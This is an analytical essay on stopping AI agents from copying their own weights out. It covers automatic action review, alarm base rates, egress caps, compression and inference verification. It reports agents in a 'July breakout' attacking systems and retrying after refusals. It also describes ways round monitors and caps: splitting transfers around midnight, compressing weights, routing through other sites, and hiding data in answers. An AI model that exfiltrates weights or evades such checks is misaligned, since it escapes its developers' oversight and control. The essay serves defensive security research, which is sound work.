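A check can fail without reaching a verdict, for example if the reviewing model times out or returns something unreadable. If the action is irreversible, the software should treat this failure as a refusal. Claude Code denies an action if Anthropic's server gives no verdict on it. OpenAI reports timeouts to the agent separately from refusals and tells it that a timeout alone doesn't show the action was unsafe. That is useful for the agent to know, but the software should still block a transfer of model weights when the check times out.

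The same default makes sense when a person doesn't answer. If an agent asks at three in the morning to send weights to a new address and nobody replies, the request should expire. At worst, this usually delays an experiment. Refusing by default can be unsafe for some actions, such as shutting down an overheating machine, but copying weights is rarely that urgent.

The developer also has to decide what happens after a refusal, because each new proposal gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. If the agent is running unattended and there is nobody to ask, Anthropic's engineering post said the software would end the run, but the newer documentation says it blocks the action and lets the agent continue. Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50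 reviews.

These limits suit ordinary coding, where most refusals are false alarms, but they are too loose for attempts to transfer weights. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of the real dangerous actions in one test. If it had a 17% chance of missing each of three independent attempts, at least one would get through 43% of the time. Its mistakes on similar actions are probably related, which would lower that figure, but there is little reason to allow a second attempt. One refused transfer of weights should be enough to suspend the agent's access until a person has reviewed what it was doing.

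### Rules, models and people

Fixed permissions are the most predictable kind of check. A rule that a machine may connect to only five addresses produces the same result every time, and an agent cannot change it by arguing. Since July, OpenAI has been restricting outgoing connections from its research clusters to a tightly controlled set of approved destinations. Network gateways and separate firewalls enforce the restrictions, and OpenAI has added controls meant to stop a compromised machine from changing its own limits.

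However, a rule can't consider an action's purpose, so strict rules also block a lot of legitimate work, and people loosen them. Anthropic found in June 2026 that about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests switched off altogether.

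Automatic review can distinguish a command the user asked for from an identical one the agent thought up. It is also faster than a person and doesn't get tired. To test the last point, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command that would not really run. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while automatic review, in the form of auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

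Using the testers as a second check on the classifier would hardly have helped. The classifier missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught six of those. Together they would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89% for the classifier alone.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a real user. But real users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to run individual actions. Most of those actions are presumably harmless, but Anthropic suspects that many users approve them by reflex. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task. People may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that people read a request properly when it is infrequent and clearly matters.

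Several developers require two-person approval for access to weights, but this is practical only when requests are infrequent. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's version. An employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. The general design Anthropic recommends gives nobody permanent access to the most critical systems. A stolen account is therefore not enough to reach the weights. Finding a colleague to approve a request might take ten minutes, which is too long for every command an agent runs but acceptable for a few requests a day.

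This kind of approval covers access for a limited period, not each action taken with it. An agent whose task requires the weights will have them once two people agree, so the developer still needs a separate check on where the file goes. Anthropic's 2025 security standard also did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders, its term for people who already have access to systems that process weights or can request it. An agent that runs training jobs fits that description fairly well. Anthropic said it was working on stronger protections for its higher security levels.

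### How often automatic review is wrong

Anthropic measured two kinds of error in auto mode: false alarms, where the check stops a harmless action, and misses, where it lets a harmful one through. The table gives the results for the one-word first stage alone and for both stages together.

| Test | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions by agents at Anthropic | 8.5% | 0.4% |
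| Misses on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets through more of the harmful actions. The 17% miss rate is the most informative one because it comes from real behaviour, but it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

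In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some proposed changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic hasn't found a rewording of the classifier's instructions that fixes this without making the classifier worse overall. For weights, a developer can avoid the problem by having the check look for a recorded two-person approval that names the file and the destination, instead of asking a model to infer permission from a conversation. If there is no such approval, the check can block the action.

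Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Some of the attacks involved sending data outside. Anthropic used the successful ones to improve the classifier, and Apollo then retested it, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

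Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report similar results for OpenAI's reviewer. It refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far and 99.3% of those in which planted instructions had hijacked the agent. On a third test, of whole runs, it succeeded 96.1% of the time, but a run counted as a success if the reviewer would have rejected any of its actions. That measure is less useful for self-exfiltration, because the reviewer could score a success by rejecting an action after the weights had already been copied out.

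Auto-review wasn't running during the July attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI also tested it afterwards on records of a set of the agents' runs. In these preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This is encouraging, especially since one refusal early in the attack might have led somebody to investigate. However, OpenAI doesn't say how many runs it tested or which dangerous actions auto-review missed, and catching most of them isn't enough if a missed action sends out the weights.

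OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for this test either. The agents were taking a hacking test, so many of the actions they were supposed to take also looked like attacks. A reviewer that flagged nearly everything would have caught the dangerous actions and made the test impossible to run. Replaying old records also can't show whether the agents would have given up after being refused or kept trying, as they did with the impossible tasks.

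None of these figures is specific to model weights, and most of the tests concern agents that are careless or have been hijacked. Anthropic tuned its classifier to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues say that auto-review isn't a defence against scheming, in which a model hides its aims. The figures are therefore better evidence about an agent that openly copies its weights to get past an obstacle than about one that plans the copying in secret.

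### A million actions a day

Suppose a developer's agents take a million actions a day, one of which is an attempt to copy the weights. If a check on every action has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it will stop about 1,000 harmless actions a day. Even if it also catches the attempt, only about 0.1% of the actions it stops will be harmful.

More generally, let p be the share of actions that are harmful, d the share of harmful actions that the check catches, and f the false-alarm rate. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a stopped action is really harmful:

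pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

When one action in a million is a real attempt to copy weights, the share of flagged actions that are real attempts depends far more on the monitor's false positive rate than on its detection rate. With a false positive rate of one in 1,000, raising the detection rate from 50% to 100% only raises that share from 0.05% to 0.1%. Then cutting the false positive rate to one in 100,000 raises it to about 9%.

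Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy while forgetting how rare the event is. Axelsson considered a small office network with 100,000 events a day, two of them real intrusions. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a detector would raise 100 false alarms a day, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real. For two-thirds of them to be real, the detector would have to catch every intrusion with a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000.

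Axelsson thought the staff would stop paying attention long before then. Studies of control rooms, such as those in power stations and paper mills, suggested that most operators would stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings were false. Nobody had done such an experiment in computer security, and he called for more research. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers partly fills this gap, although it concerned requests for approval rather than alarms.

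Axelsson was writing about detectors that only warn people, which achieve nothing if everyone ignores the warnings. A blocked transfer stays blocked even if nobody reads the notice. False alarms therefore do less damage to a check that blocks actions than to one that only reports them, as long as a tired person can't release the blocked actions. Reviewing 1,000 of them at a minute each would take nearly 17 hours, and someone who had found the first 900 harmless would quite likely approve a real attempt to copy the weights too.

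Claude Code returns refusals to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the job, so a false alarm mostly leads to another attempt instead of interrupting someone. The disadvantage is that worrying refusals look much like the many harmless ones. A developer that never investigates refusals might stop an agent from copying its weights and then give it the same access the next day.

### Checking only the actions that matter

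The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to check fewer actions. OpenAI's auto-review doesn't check anything an agent can already do inside its sandbox. In Trębacz and colleagues' illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and the other 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. In four of those cases the agent continued by a safer route, and in the other three it stopped to ask the user. Users approving requests themselves would have had to answer all 720.

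A check for self-exfiltration can be much narrower, because it only has to cover actions that read or move weights, change who can access them, or open a path out of the network. If a thousand of the million daily actions fall into these groups, and the real attempt is among them, the check has to find one action in a thousand instead of one in a million, which is manageable.

| Actions checked each day | False-alarm rate | Harmless actions stopped | Share of stopped actions that are real, if the check catches the attempt |
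|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 8.5% | 85,000 | 0.001% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4% | 4,000 | 0.02% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 8.5% | 85 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 4 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 50% |

Checking fewer actions also reduces delay, because each checked action has to wait for a separate model to respond before it can run. At two seconds per check, a million checks a day would add a total of 23 days of waiting across all the agents, while a thousand would add 33 minutes.

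A check that covers fewer actions can also flag a larger share of them. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier missed only 1.8% of the artificial attempts to send data outside, compared with 5.7% for both stages together, but it had a false-alarm rate of 8.5%. At that rate it would stop 85,000 out of a million harmless actions, but only 85 out of a thousand. One person could review those 85 in under three hours, taking two minutes on each to find out what the transfer was for. The real number would probably be higher, since actions that involve weights look more suspicious than ordinary coding, but it could rise a lot before reviewing them became unworkable.

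A narrow check doesn't cover the preparation for an action. OpenAI drew this lesson from events in July, when agents combined software flaws, login details and permissions that might each have seemed minor on their own. Auto mode partly addresses this problem. Its classifier receives the agent's earlier actions along with the new one, treats a chain of linked commands as a single action, and checks the contents of a script the agent has written before letting it run. When an agent delegates work to another agent, the classifier checks the task at the start and the second agent's actions at the end.

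These measures work best when one session contains all the relevant evidence. But the agents in the July attack shared their findings on a message board, so a reviewer that receives one agent's history might find nothing wrong with that agent's share of the work. Combining the histories of hundreds of agents would help, but it would bring back the work of checking everything.

Self-exfiltration is easier to block than most threats of this kind because, however harmless the preparation looks, the weights still have to leave some machine. Checks on the systems that store the weights and at the network's connections to the outside would apply to every agent, without reconstructing what led up to the transfer. The developer should put these checks in the storage and network equipment as well as in the scaffold, since the scaffold's check covers only the commands that pass through it. But a check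 that judges each transfer separately doesn't track how much data has left in total.

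## Limiting how much data can leave

An agent might get a 1 TB file past a check on individual transfers by sending it in a thousand small pieces that each look harmless. An egress limit caps the total amount of data that can leave, regardless of what the data is or who approved sending it.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who later helped investigate the July breakout, argued for such limits in 2024. Model weights are so large that a cap on outgoing data might hold them back while still letting a company do business. Most secrets are too small for this to work, since a cap tight enough to keep in a password or an email would also block ordinary business. If only 100 GB a day can leave a data centre, a 1 TB file takes at least ten days to get out, compared with 2.2 hours over an unrestricted connection of 1 gigabit a second.

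The cap works even if an agent fully controls the inference server, as long as separate equipment enforces it. A simple device on the only cable out of the building can count the outgoing data and block anything over the limit. The device doesn't have to interpret the data, so it needs far less software than a server, which makes it easier to inspect and harder to break into. Brown and colleagues rate upload limits among the simplest and most effective defences against weight theft.

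Greenblatt, who acknowledged not being a security expert, was more cautious and guessed that developers had about a 25% chance of cheaply making theft impossible for anyone who didn't also get past the data centre's physical security. Greenblatt put the chance that a cap would be useful without such a strong guarantee at about 60%.

The developer also has to choose between limiting the daily total and limiting the rate. If the limit is 100 GB a day and resets at midnight, an agent could send 100 GB of the 119 GB model from the Palisade tests just before midnight and the rest just after, finishing the transfer in 16 minutes at 1 gigabit a second. A rate cap of about 9 megabits a second allows the same daily total, but the transfer would take more than 28 hours.

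### What customers have to receive

A developer can't cap outgoing data below the amount its customers are supposed to receive. One rough estimate puts OpenAI's text output near 1 TB a day, which is about the size of a frontier model's weights. With a cap at that level, all the weights could leave in about a day.

An agent that used the entire allowance would cut off every customer, and somebody would notice. It would be less likely to be noticed if it used only the spare capacity, so the spare capacity matters as much as the cap. If customers normally receive 1 TB a day and the developer sets the cap at 1.2 TB to allow for busy periods, the agent can send 200 GB a day and needs five days to copy 1 TB of weights.

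The developer also has to add up the caps at every site that holds the weights. Ten data centres, each limited to 100 GB a day, could together leak 1 TB in a day. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more extreme case, in which an attacker controls 10,000 servers and takes one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. Such a leak could finish before anyone had time to respond.

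Greenblatt thought the data leaving a developer's servers was reasonably likely to be similar in size to the weights of the developer's most capable model, and that compression might make it somewhat smaller. In one illustration, a model with 100 TB of weights wrote a short book for every person on Earth, and very good compression reduced the 8 billion books to about 10 TB. But the top open models are still only around 1 TB. Greenblatt later called the proposal to limit outgoing data somewhat less compelling because developers were moving towards smaller models. On the other hand, customers don't usually receive a model's private reasoning, which keeps outgoing traffic down.

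### Compressing the answers

A developer can lower the cap by compressing the text before it leaves. Language models are unusually good at this because they assign a probability to every possible next token. Arithmetic coding uses those probabilities to give likely tokens short codes. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. The protected server encodes the text with a small model and sends only the codes, and a computer outside runs the same model to turn them back into text. The small model has to be one the developer is willing to lose, such as an open model.

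In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary open model to compress the text of real chatbot conversations to 18% of its original size. Adding small adapters, each trained on one kind of text, reduced it to 9%, or to 10% when the software had to choose an adapter based only on the customer's prompt. At 10%, a terabyte of daily text becomes 100 GB, the cap in the ten-day example.

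An answer doesn't have to reach the customer word for word if a shorter version is equally useful. When Rinberg and colleagues asked the model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible, the compressed text was about 3.4% to 3.9% of the original size. They report no loss of accuracy on a maths test and a coding test. A customer who wanted an essay or a careful explanation might be less happy with the short version.

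Their most extreme method resembles Twenty Questions. A small model (Anthropic's Haiku) attempts a problem and then asks a large one (Opus) ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. The protected server can run its own copy of Haiku to work out the questions, so only the ten answers have to leave it. Together they take up ten bits, which is between 0.06% and 0.4% of the size of a typical response from Opus.

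This method isn't ready for customers. It recovered 23% of the problems that Haiku got wrong and a larger model got right on a test of school maths, and 7% on a much harder maths competition. The best result, 72%, came from a set of only 12 problems. On several tests Haiku did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, and on the maths competition it did slightly better. Much of the improvement therefore came from Haiku rechecking its own work without Opus.

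The table below assumes that customers receive 1 TB of text a day before compression, that the cap equals the compressed size of that text, and that a thief uses the entire cap.

| Method | Size of the text afterwards | Cap per day | Time for 1 TB of weights to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 100% | 1 TB | 1 day |
| Standard file compression | 33% | 330 GB | 3 days |
| Small language model | 18% | 180 GB | 5.6 days |
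| Small language model with adapters | 10% | 100 GB | 10 days |
| Short rewrite, then compression | 3.4% | 34 GB | 29 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.06–0.4% | 0.6–4 GB | 8 months to 4.6 years, if it worked reliably |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the percentages come from different kinds of text. For example, the adapters were tested on chatbot conversations and the rewriting on maths and code. A developer would have to measure its own traffic, including agent output, before relying on any of these figures.

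### Compressing the weights

Compression also helps a thief, because a smaller file gets through the cap sooner. Brown and colleagues modelled how long the theft through fake user accounts, described earlier, would take. The transfer time in days is:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the size of the weights in bits, and c is the compressed size as a fraction of the original. E is the amount of data each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of that data that can carry stolen weights. The formula works only if c is a fraction, although the paper describes it as a "multiplicative reduction". If compression shrinks the file to a sixteenth of its size, c is 1/16. Using 16 would give a longer sending time for the compressed file than for the original.

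Brown and colleagues consider a model with 1.8 trillion weights at two bytes each, or 3.6 TB. They assume 200,000 accounts that each receive ten pages of text a day, and that a tenth of the data is usable, so a thief would get 0.6 GB a day. Stealing the full file would take 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. Compressing it to 1/32 of its size would shorten this to 188 days. If the developer had a 0.1% chance of noticing on any given day, compression would raise the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed from about 0.25% to 83%.

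The type of traffic matters even more than compression. If each account also received one image a day, the compressed file could be sent out in less than four days. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest that developers physically separate the servers that hold a language model's weights from the systems that send out images, audio and video. The cap on data leaving the weight servers then only needs to allow for text.

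Brown and colleagues tested how far weights can shrink by compressing two open models and then retraining them to recover some of the lost ability. Companies compress models too, but theirs must run efficiently straight away. A thief can accept a damaged model and repair it later, so the file can be much smaller. The table shows the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets about 25%.

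| Model | Bits per weight | Score after compression | Score before compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 2.03 | 55.5% | 56.5% |
| 1.5 billion weights | 1.15 | 54.9% | 56.5% |
| 1.5 billion weights | 0.58 | 48.4% | 56.5% |
| 7 billion weights | 3.01 | 65.5% | 70.5% |
| 7 billion weights | 2.26 | 61.2% | 70.5% |
| 7 billion weights | 1.52 | 48.5% | 70.5% |

The best result came from the smaller model, which lost only 1.6 percentage points of accuracy on the exam when compressed to 1.15 bits per weight. The paper calls this sixteenfold compression, but 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to fourteenfold. Exam accuracy also understates the damage. On ordinary web text, the probability the compressed model assigned to the correct next token fell by about a third on average.

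The larger model did much worse. At 1.52 bits per weight, it lost 22 points, about half its margin over guessing. Brown and colleagues retrained it on only 50 million tokens, compared with a billion for the smaller model, so more retraining might have recovered more of the loss. At 3.01 bits, an existing compression method did as well as theirs.

They nevertheless suggest that large models may be easier to compress. For a model with 70 billion weights, they estimate that 0.1 bits per weight might be enough, which would be 160-fold compression. They based this estimate on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and didn't run full tests of whether the model still worked, so more research is needed before assuming that a cap on outgoing data has to be 160 times lower.

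Compression shrinks weights less if the developer already stores them at low precision. A trillion weights take up 1 TB at one byte each and about 144 GB at 1.15 bits each, a sevenfold reduction. If the developer stores each weight in half a byte, the reduction is only about three and a half times. Sending out the 144 GB file would take about a day and a half under a cap of 100 GB a day.

Developers can try to make weights harder to compress, but this has had little effect so far. When Brown and colleagues retrained a model for this purpose, the cost of compressing it rose by 3–10%. They also tried changing a model's weights at regular intervals, without changing its answers, so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together. They found that a thief could partly undo these changes, though recovering a whole model looked much harder than recovering one layer.

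### What the extra days are worth

If the developer has a chance p of noticing a transfer on any given day, the chance of not noticing it for T days is (1 − p)ᵀ. With a 1% daily chance, a transfer that takes 100 days escapes notice about 37% of the time. If the thief compresses the file sixteenfold, the transfer takes about six days and escapes notice about 94% of the time.

| File and cap | Days | Unnoticed, at a 1% daily chance of discovery | Unnoticed, at a 10% daily chance |
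|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB at 100 GB a day | 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 144 GB at 100 GB a day | 1.4 | 99% | 86% |
| 1 TB at 10 GB a day | 100 | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 144 GB at 10 GB a day | 14 | 87% | 22% |

A cap therefore helps little if the developer rarely checks its traffic. If a transfer takes ten days and the developer has a 1% chance of noticing it each day, it will catch only about one in ten. To catch 95% of these transfers, it would need about a 26% chance of noticing each day.

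The July breakout gives some idea of how much a cap would have helped. With a cap of 100 GB a day, 1.15 TB, slightly more than a full copy of a 1 TB model, could still have left in the eleven and a half days before OpenAI's decisive alert. The cap would have made far more difference after the alert. Responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours later, and in that time only about 23 GB could have left, instead of 2.5 TB at 1 gigabit a second. A response within 30 minutes would have limited the loss after the alert to about 2 GB.

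A low enough cap can thus turn a concentrated threat into a drawn-out one. The agent may still need only one command to start the transfer, and reviewers who read a random 1% of its actions are no more likely to find that command than before. But the transfer leaves new evidence in the network records every day. A team that reads those records each morning has ten or even a hundred chances to stop the transfer before it finishes, so review after the fact works again, provided the team reviews the traffic as well as the agents' transcripts.

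Stopping a transfer late is still worthwhile. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it, so a developer that cuts the connection on the ninth day of a ten-day transfer has probably prevented most of the harm.

The formula is too optimistic in one way, because it treats each day as an independent chance to catch a leak, whereas a monitor that misses a leak once will probably miss it again. It is too pessimistic in another, because it leaves out the possibility that a more active thief is easier to notice, an omission Brown and colleagues acknowledge.

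Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues point out that a model stolen over months or years may no longer be valuable by the time the thief has all of it. As with the earlier argument about newer models, this is less reassuring about harms that depend on a fixed level of ability.

### Checking the traffic that the cap allows

A cap on outgoing data can't be zero while customers are receiving answers, and an attacker who controls the inference server could hide pieces of the weights in those answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues propose a check called inference verification. A language model picks its tokens partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. A second, trusted server with the same weights, prompt and seed should therefore produce almost the same answer. If the customer received something different, someone may have tampered with the answer.

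The two answers don't always match even when nobody has interfered, because small rounding differences between machines occasionally change a token. The check therefore has to tolerate some mismatches, and an attacker can try to leak data while staying within that limit. The aim is to make any such leak very slow.

On an open model with 30 billion weights, the check left less than 0.5% of the outgoing information available to an attacker. For a 1 TB model with about 1 TB of traffic a day, Rinberg and colleagues estimate that the check would extend the theft from about one day to more than 200. If the attacker first compressed the weights to 144 GB, the theft would take about 29 days. The check doesn't take much computation, because a model can typically process existing text three to ten times as fast as it can write new text.

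False alarms have been a bigger problem. The 2025 paper's summary gives a false-alarm rate below 1%, while its list of contributions gives 0.01%, a large difference for a check that judges every token. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) turned the 2025 rule into an alarm that went off at the first token it classed as dangerous. The alarm went off in at least 98% of simulated runs of 250 harmless answers. It also completely missed the simpler of two kinds of simulated leak. The 2025 paper hadn't specified how to combine warnings over time, so this tested only one way to use its rule.

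The replacement method gathers evidence across many answers in a running score. The score starts at 1 and rises when answers differ from the trusted server's in ways that are unusual for harmless traffic. The method sizes the changes in the score so that harmless traffic doesn't raise it on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then guarantees that harmless traffic has at most a 1 in 200 chance (0.5%) of ever pushing the score to 200, however long the monitoring continues. Allowing another 0.5% for errors in measuring normal traffic limits the chance of any false alarm to 1%.

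The new method raised no false alarms in the tests. It caught the simpler leak in every simulated run on all four models, typically within 6 to 14 answers. More careful leaks were harder to detect, and on one model it caught none of them within 250 answers. A busy service produces 250 answers quickly, so longer monitoring might catch more. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues think the leaks it misses may be too slow to steal a whole model, though these leaks could still carry small secrets. The guarantee also depends on future traffic resembling the traffic the developer used to set up the monitor. A change in the serving software or in what customers ask for might require setting it up again.

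Inference verification has a more basic gap when it comes to self-exfiltration. It detects a server whose output differs from what the model would normally produce. As Rinberg and colleagues note, it doesn't protect against a model that reveals its own weights as intended behaviour, because the trusted server would produce the same text. Most models can't read their own weights while they answer a customer, so this gap matters mainly for agents whose work gives them access to the weight files.

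### What developers have built

Anthropic announced "preliminary" egress controls in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its systems can block suspicious traffic when they detect an unusual amount of outgoing data. The company described the controls as more experimental than its other security measures, most of which were standard practice elsewhere. It expected to lower the limits until even an attacker who had significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. Setting limits also forced the company to find out what data was leaving its networks, which it said improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

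Egress limits are still among the ten controls listed in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The public version hides caveats on six of the ten controls and doesn't reveal which six. Outsiders therefore can't tell how low the limits are, how many exceptions they have, or whether they would delay a thief by hours or by months. Anthropic acknowledges that its protections aren't designed to stop the most capable state attackers.

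Anthropic has made more visible progress on checking its traffic. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated on 19 October 2026, describes a prototype that runs on real customer traffic and checks that the outputs come from a particular set of weights. While developing it, Anthropic began digitally signing all of its internal token traffic, and the signatures have already revealed one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic hasn't published the slowest leak the prototype could detect.

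A stricter alternative is to keep weights on airgapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that it might eventually have to do this and saw egress limits as a step toward it. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security practices and planned to run some inference systems in isolated environments soon. Most of that work went into measuring how much the isolation would slow people down, and the company had not put comparable effort into physical security.

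The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) puts weights in isolated areas called weight enclaves. One of its central requirements is that hardware enforce a fixed cap on how much data can leave them. The cap is meant to prevent theft even if nobody detects the attempt, which is a more ambitious aim than delaying the thief until somebody does. SL5 is the highest of RAND's five security levels, for systems that could plausibly withstand the most capable states, and the standard is meant to help developers reach it by 2028 or 2029. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the project behind the standard, which has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies and data-centre operators.

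The guidance assumes that a model is much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave, and it requires other controls where it isn't. A 1 TB model that produces 1 TB of text a day clearly doesn't meet this condition without compression. A developer could meet it more easily for a model that only its own staff use, since that model has no customers to serve. This helps because a developer's most capable model is often unreleased.

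### Transfers that go around the cap

AI companies have legitimate reasons to move weights quickly. They copy new models to the data centres that serve customers, back up checkpoints and sometimes train one model across several sites. A limit of 100 GB a day would slow these transfers as much as it slows theft, so sending a 1 TB model to a second data centre would take 10 days.

Exempting transfers between the company's own sites from the cap would make those transfers the easiest way out. If the second site has a looser cap, an agent can move the weights there first and send them out from there, bypassing the strict cap at the first site. To prevent this, the SL5 guidance confines each enclave to a single building and forbids direct network connections between enclaves. When a transfer would exceed the cap, staff have to carry the data by hand on encrypted drives.

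Carrying drives is practical for delivering a finished model every few weeks, but much less so for training across several sites, which normally have to exchange data continually. The standard mentions training methods that would synchronise the sites once a day by physical delivery, but treats this as speculative and lists it as an open question. Drives also bring back the risk that a person will carry data out, since some terabyte drives fit in a pocket.

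A less disruptive option is a separate fast connection that stays closed until two people approve a particular file and destination. The cap would then cover all other traffic. This works only if approvals are rare and the connection closes after each transfer. In 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps for security in general, which suggests that exceptions accumulate in practice.

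The weights may also be in data centres the developer doesn't run, where a cap in its own data centres wouldn't slow down a transfer. Anthropic also sells access to Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so it has to rely partly on their networks. In its 2025 report, Anthropic requires outside partners to have equivalent security and gives examples such as access approval and audit logs. The examples don't include egress limits, although the list isn't meant to be complete.

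Employees' computers are another possible way around the limit. Researchers may want to download large logs or test results, and a cap that allowed this freely would also leave room for weights to get out. Greenblatt suggested moving this work to a second data centre next to the first, with its own restrictions, so that large amounts of data could move between the two without reaching anyone's laptop.

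A cap on outgoing data can't prevent the theft of small files. A company that adapts an open model to its own needs might have only a small adapter to protect, perhaps 10 to 200 MB. If its staff normally receive 0.7 GB a day, even a 200 MB adapter could leave within seven hours at that rate. Stolen passwords and an agent's scaffold are also small enough to get out under a cap. A cap also has no effect on a rogue internal deployment, because the weights never cross the boundary. Greenblatt thought that an attacker who couldn't get the weights out might use the developer's own chips instead, and considered this a serious problem, though less bad than losing the weights.

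## How many mistakes a safeguard can afford

Caps on outgoing data have exceptions, and checks on individual transfers sometimes let a bad one through, so a developer has to work out how many failures it can tolerate. Most software can be judged by its average performance. A spam filter that misses 1% of spam is good, because each miss only wastes a few seconds of someone's time. But if a safeguard stops 99 attempts to copy the weights and misses the hundredth, the developer has still lost control of the weights.

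*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes a system's capability, which average benchmark accuracy measures, from its reliability, which is whether it works dependably over a stated period and under stated conditions. An error budget quantifies the reliability a safeguard needs as the largest number or rate of misses compatible with the risk a developer will accept.

### From a yearly risk to a miss rate

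Suppose a developer will accept a 1% chance per year that an agent copies the weights out. Let q be the probability that the safeguard misses a given attempt.

If the developer permanently halts the system the first time it catches an attempt, the agent can copy its weights out only if the safeguard misses the first attempt. Even if the agent is certain to try, the chance of loss is no higher than the miss rate, q, so a miss rate of 1 in 100 is enough to keep that chance to 1 in 100.

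If work resumes after each catch and agents make 20 attempts in the year, the safeguard has to stop all 20. If the attempts are independent and the safeguard misses each one with probability q, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − q)²⁰. To keep that chance to 1%, q has to be about 1 in 2,000. Dividing the accepted risk by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. This shortcut is safe even if the attempts aren't independent, because the chance of missing at least one attempt can't be greater than the sum of the chances of missing each one.

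| Miss rate | Chance of loss if the first catch halts the system | If work resumes, 5 attempts | If work resumes, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 17% | 61% | 98% |
| 5.7% | 5.7% | 25% | 69% |
| 1.8% | 1.8% | 8.7% | 30% |
| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.25% | 1% |

The three highest miss rates in the table are those Anthropic measured for its coding classifier. At those rates, a developer that kept resuming work would far exceed its budget, though a narrower check might have a lower miss rate.

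The 1% of attempts that a safeguard misses may all use the same method, in which case an agent that finds that method will succeed every time. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026), which analyses attackers who question a language model over many turns, therefore defines a monitor's miss rate by its worst case, so that its limit on the chance of failure holds for any strategy the attacker uses. Ideally, a developer should apply its error budget to the worst case too, although this is much harder to measure than the average.

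### What happens after a catch

In this example, halting after the first catch makes the allowable miss rate 20 times higher, without any improvement to the monitor. The response to a catch is therefore part of the safeguard, and a developer that reports only its monitor's accuracy hasn't given enough information to assess that safeguard.

No developer will shut down its agents permanently at every alarm, since most alarms are false. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe milder responses, such as auditing the incident or replacing the suspicious action with one from a more trusted model. They think that even flags raised with extreme confidence should usually lead to an audit instead of a shutdown, except when a fast response is critical. Copying weights seems to be one of those exceptions, which is another reason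 to suspend an agent after one refused transfer until an audit clears it.

The audit can also go wrong. Suppose reviewers wrongly clear a share r of the real attempts that the safeguard catches, and the agent tries again whenever they do. The chance that it gets a second attempt is (1 − q)r, the chance that it gets a third is that number squared, and so on. Adding up the chance of a miss at each attempt gives a total chance of loss of:

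q / (1 − (1 − q)r)

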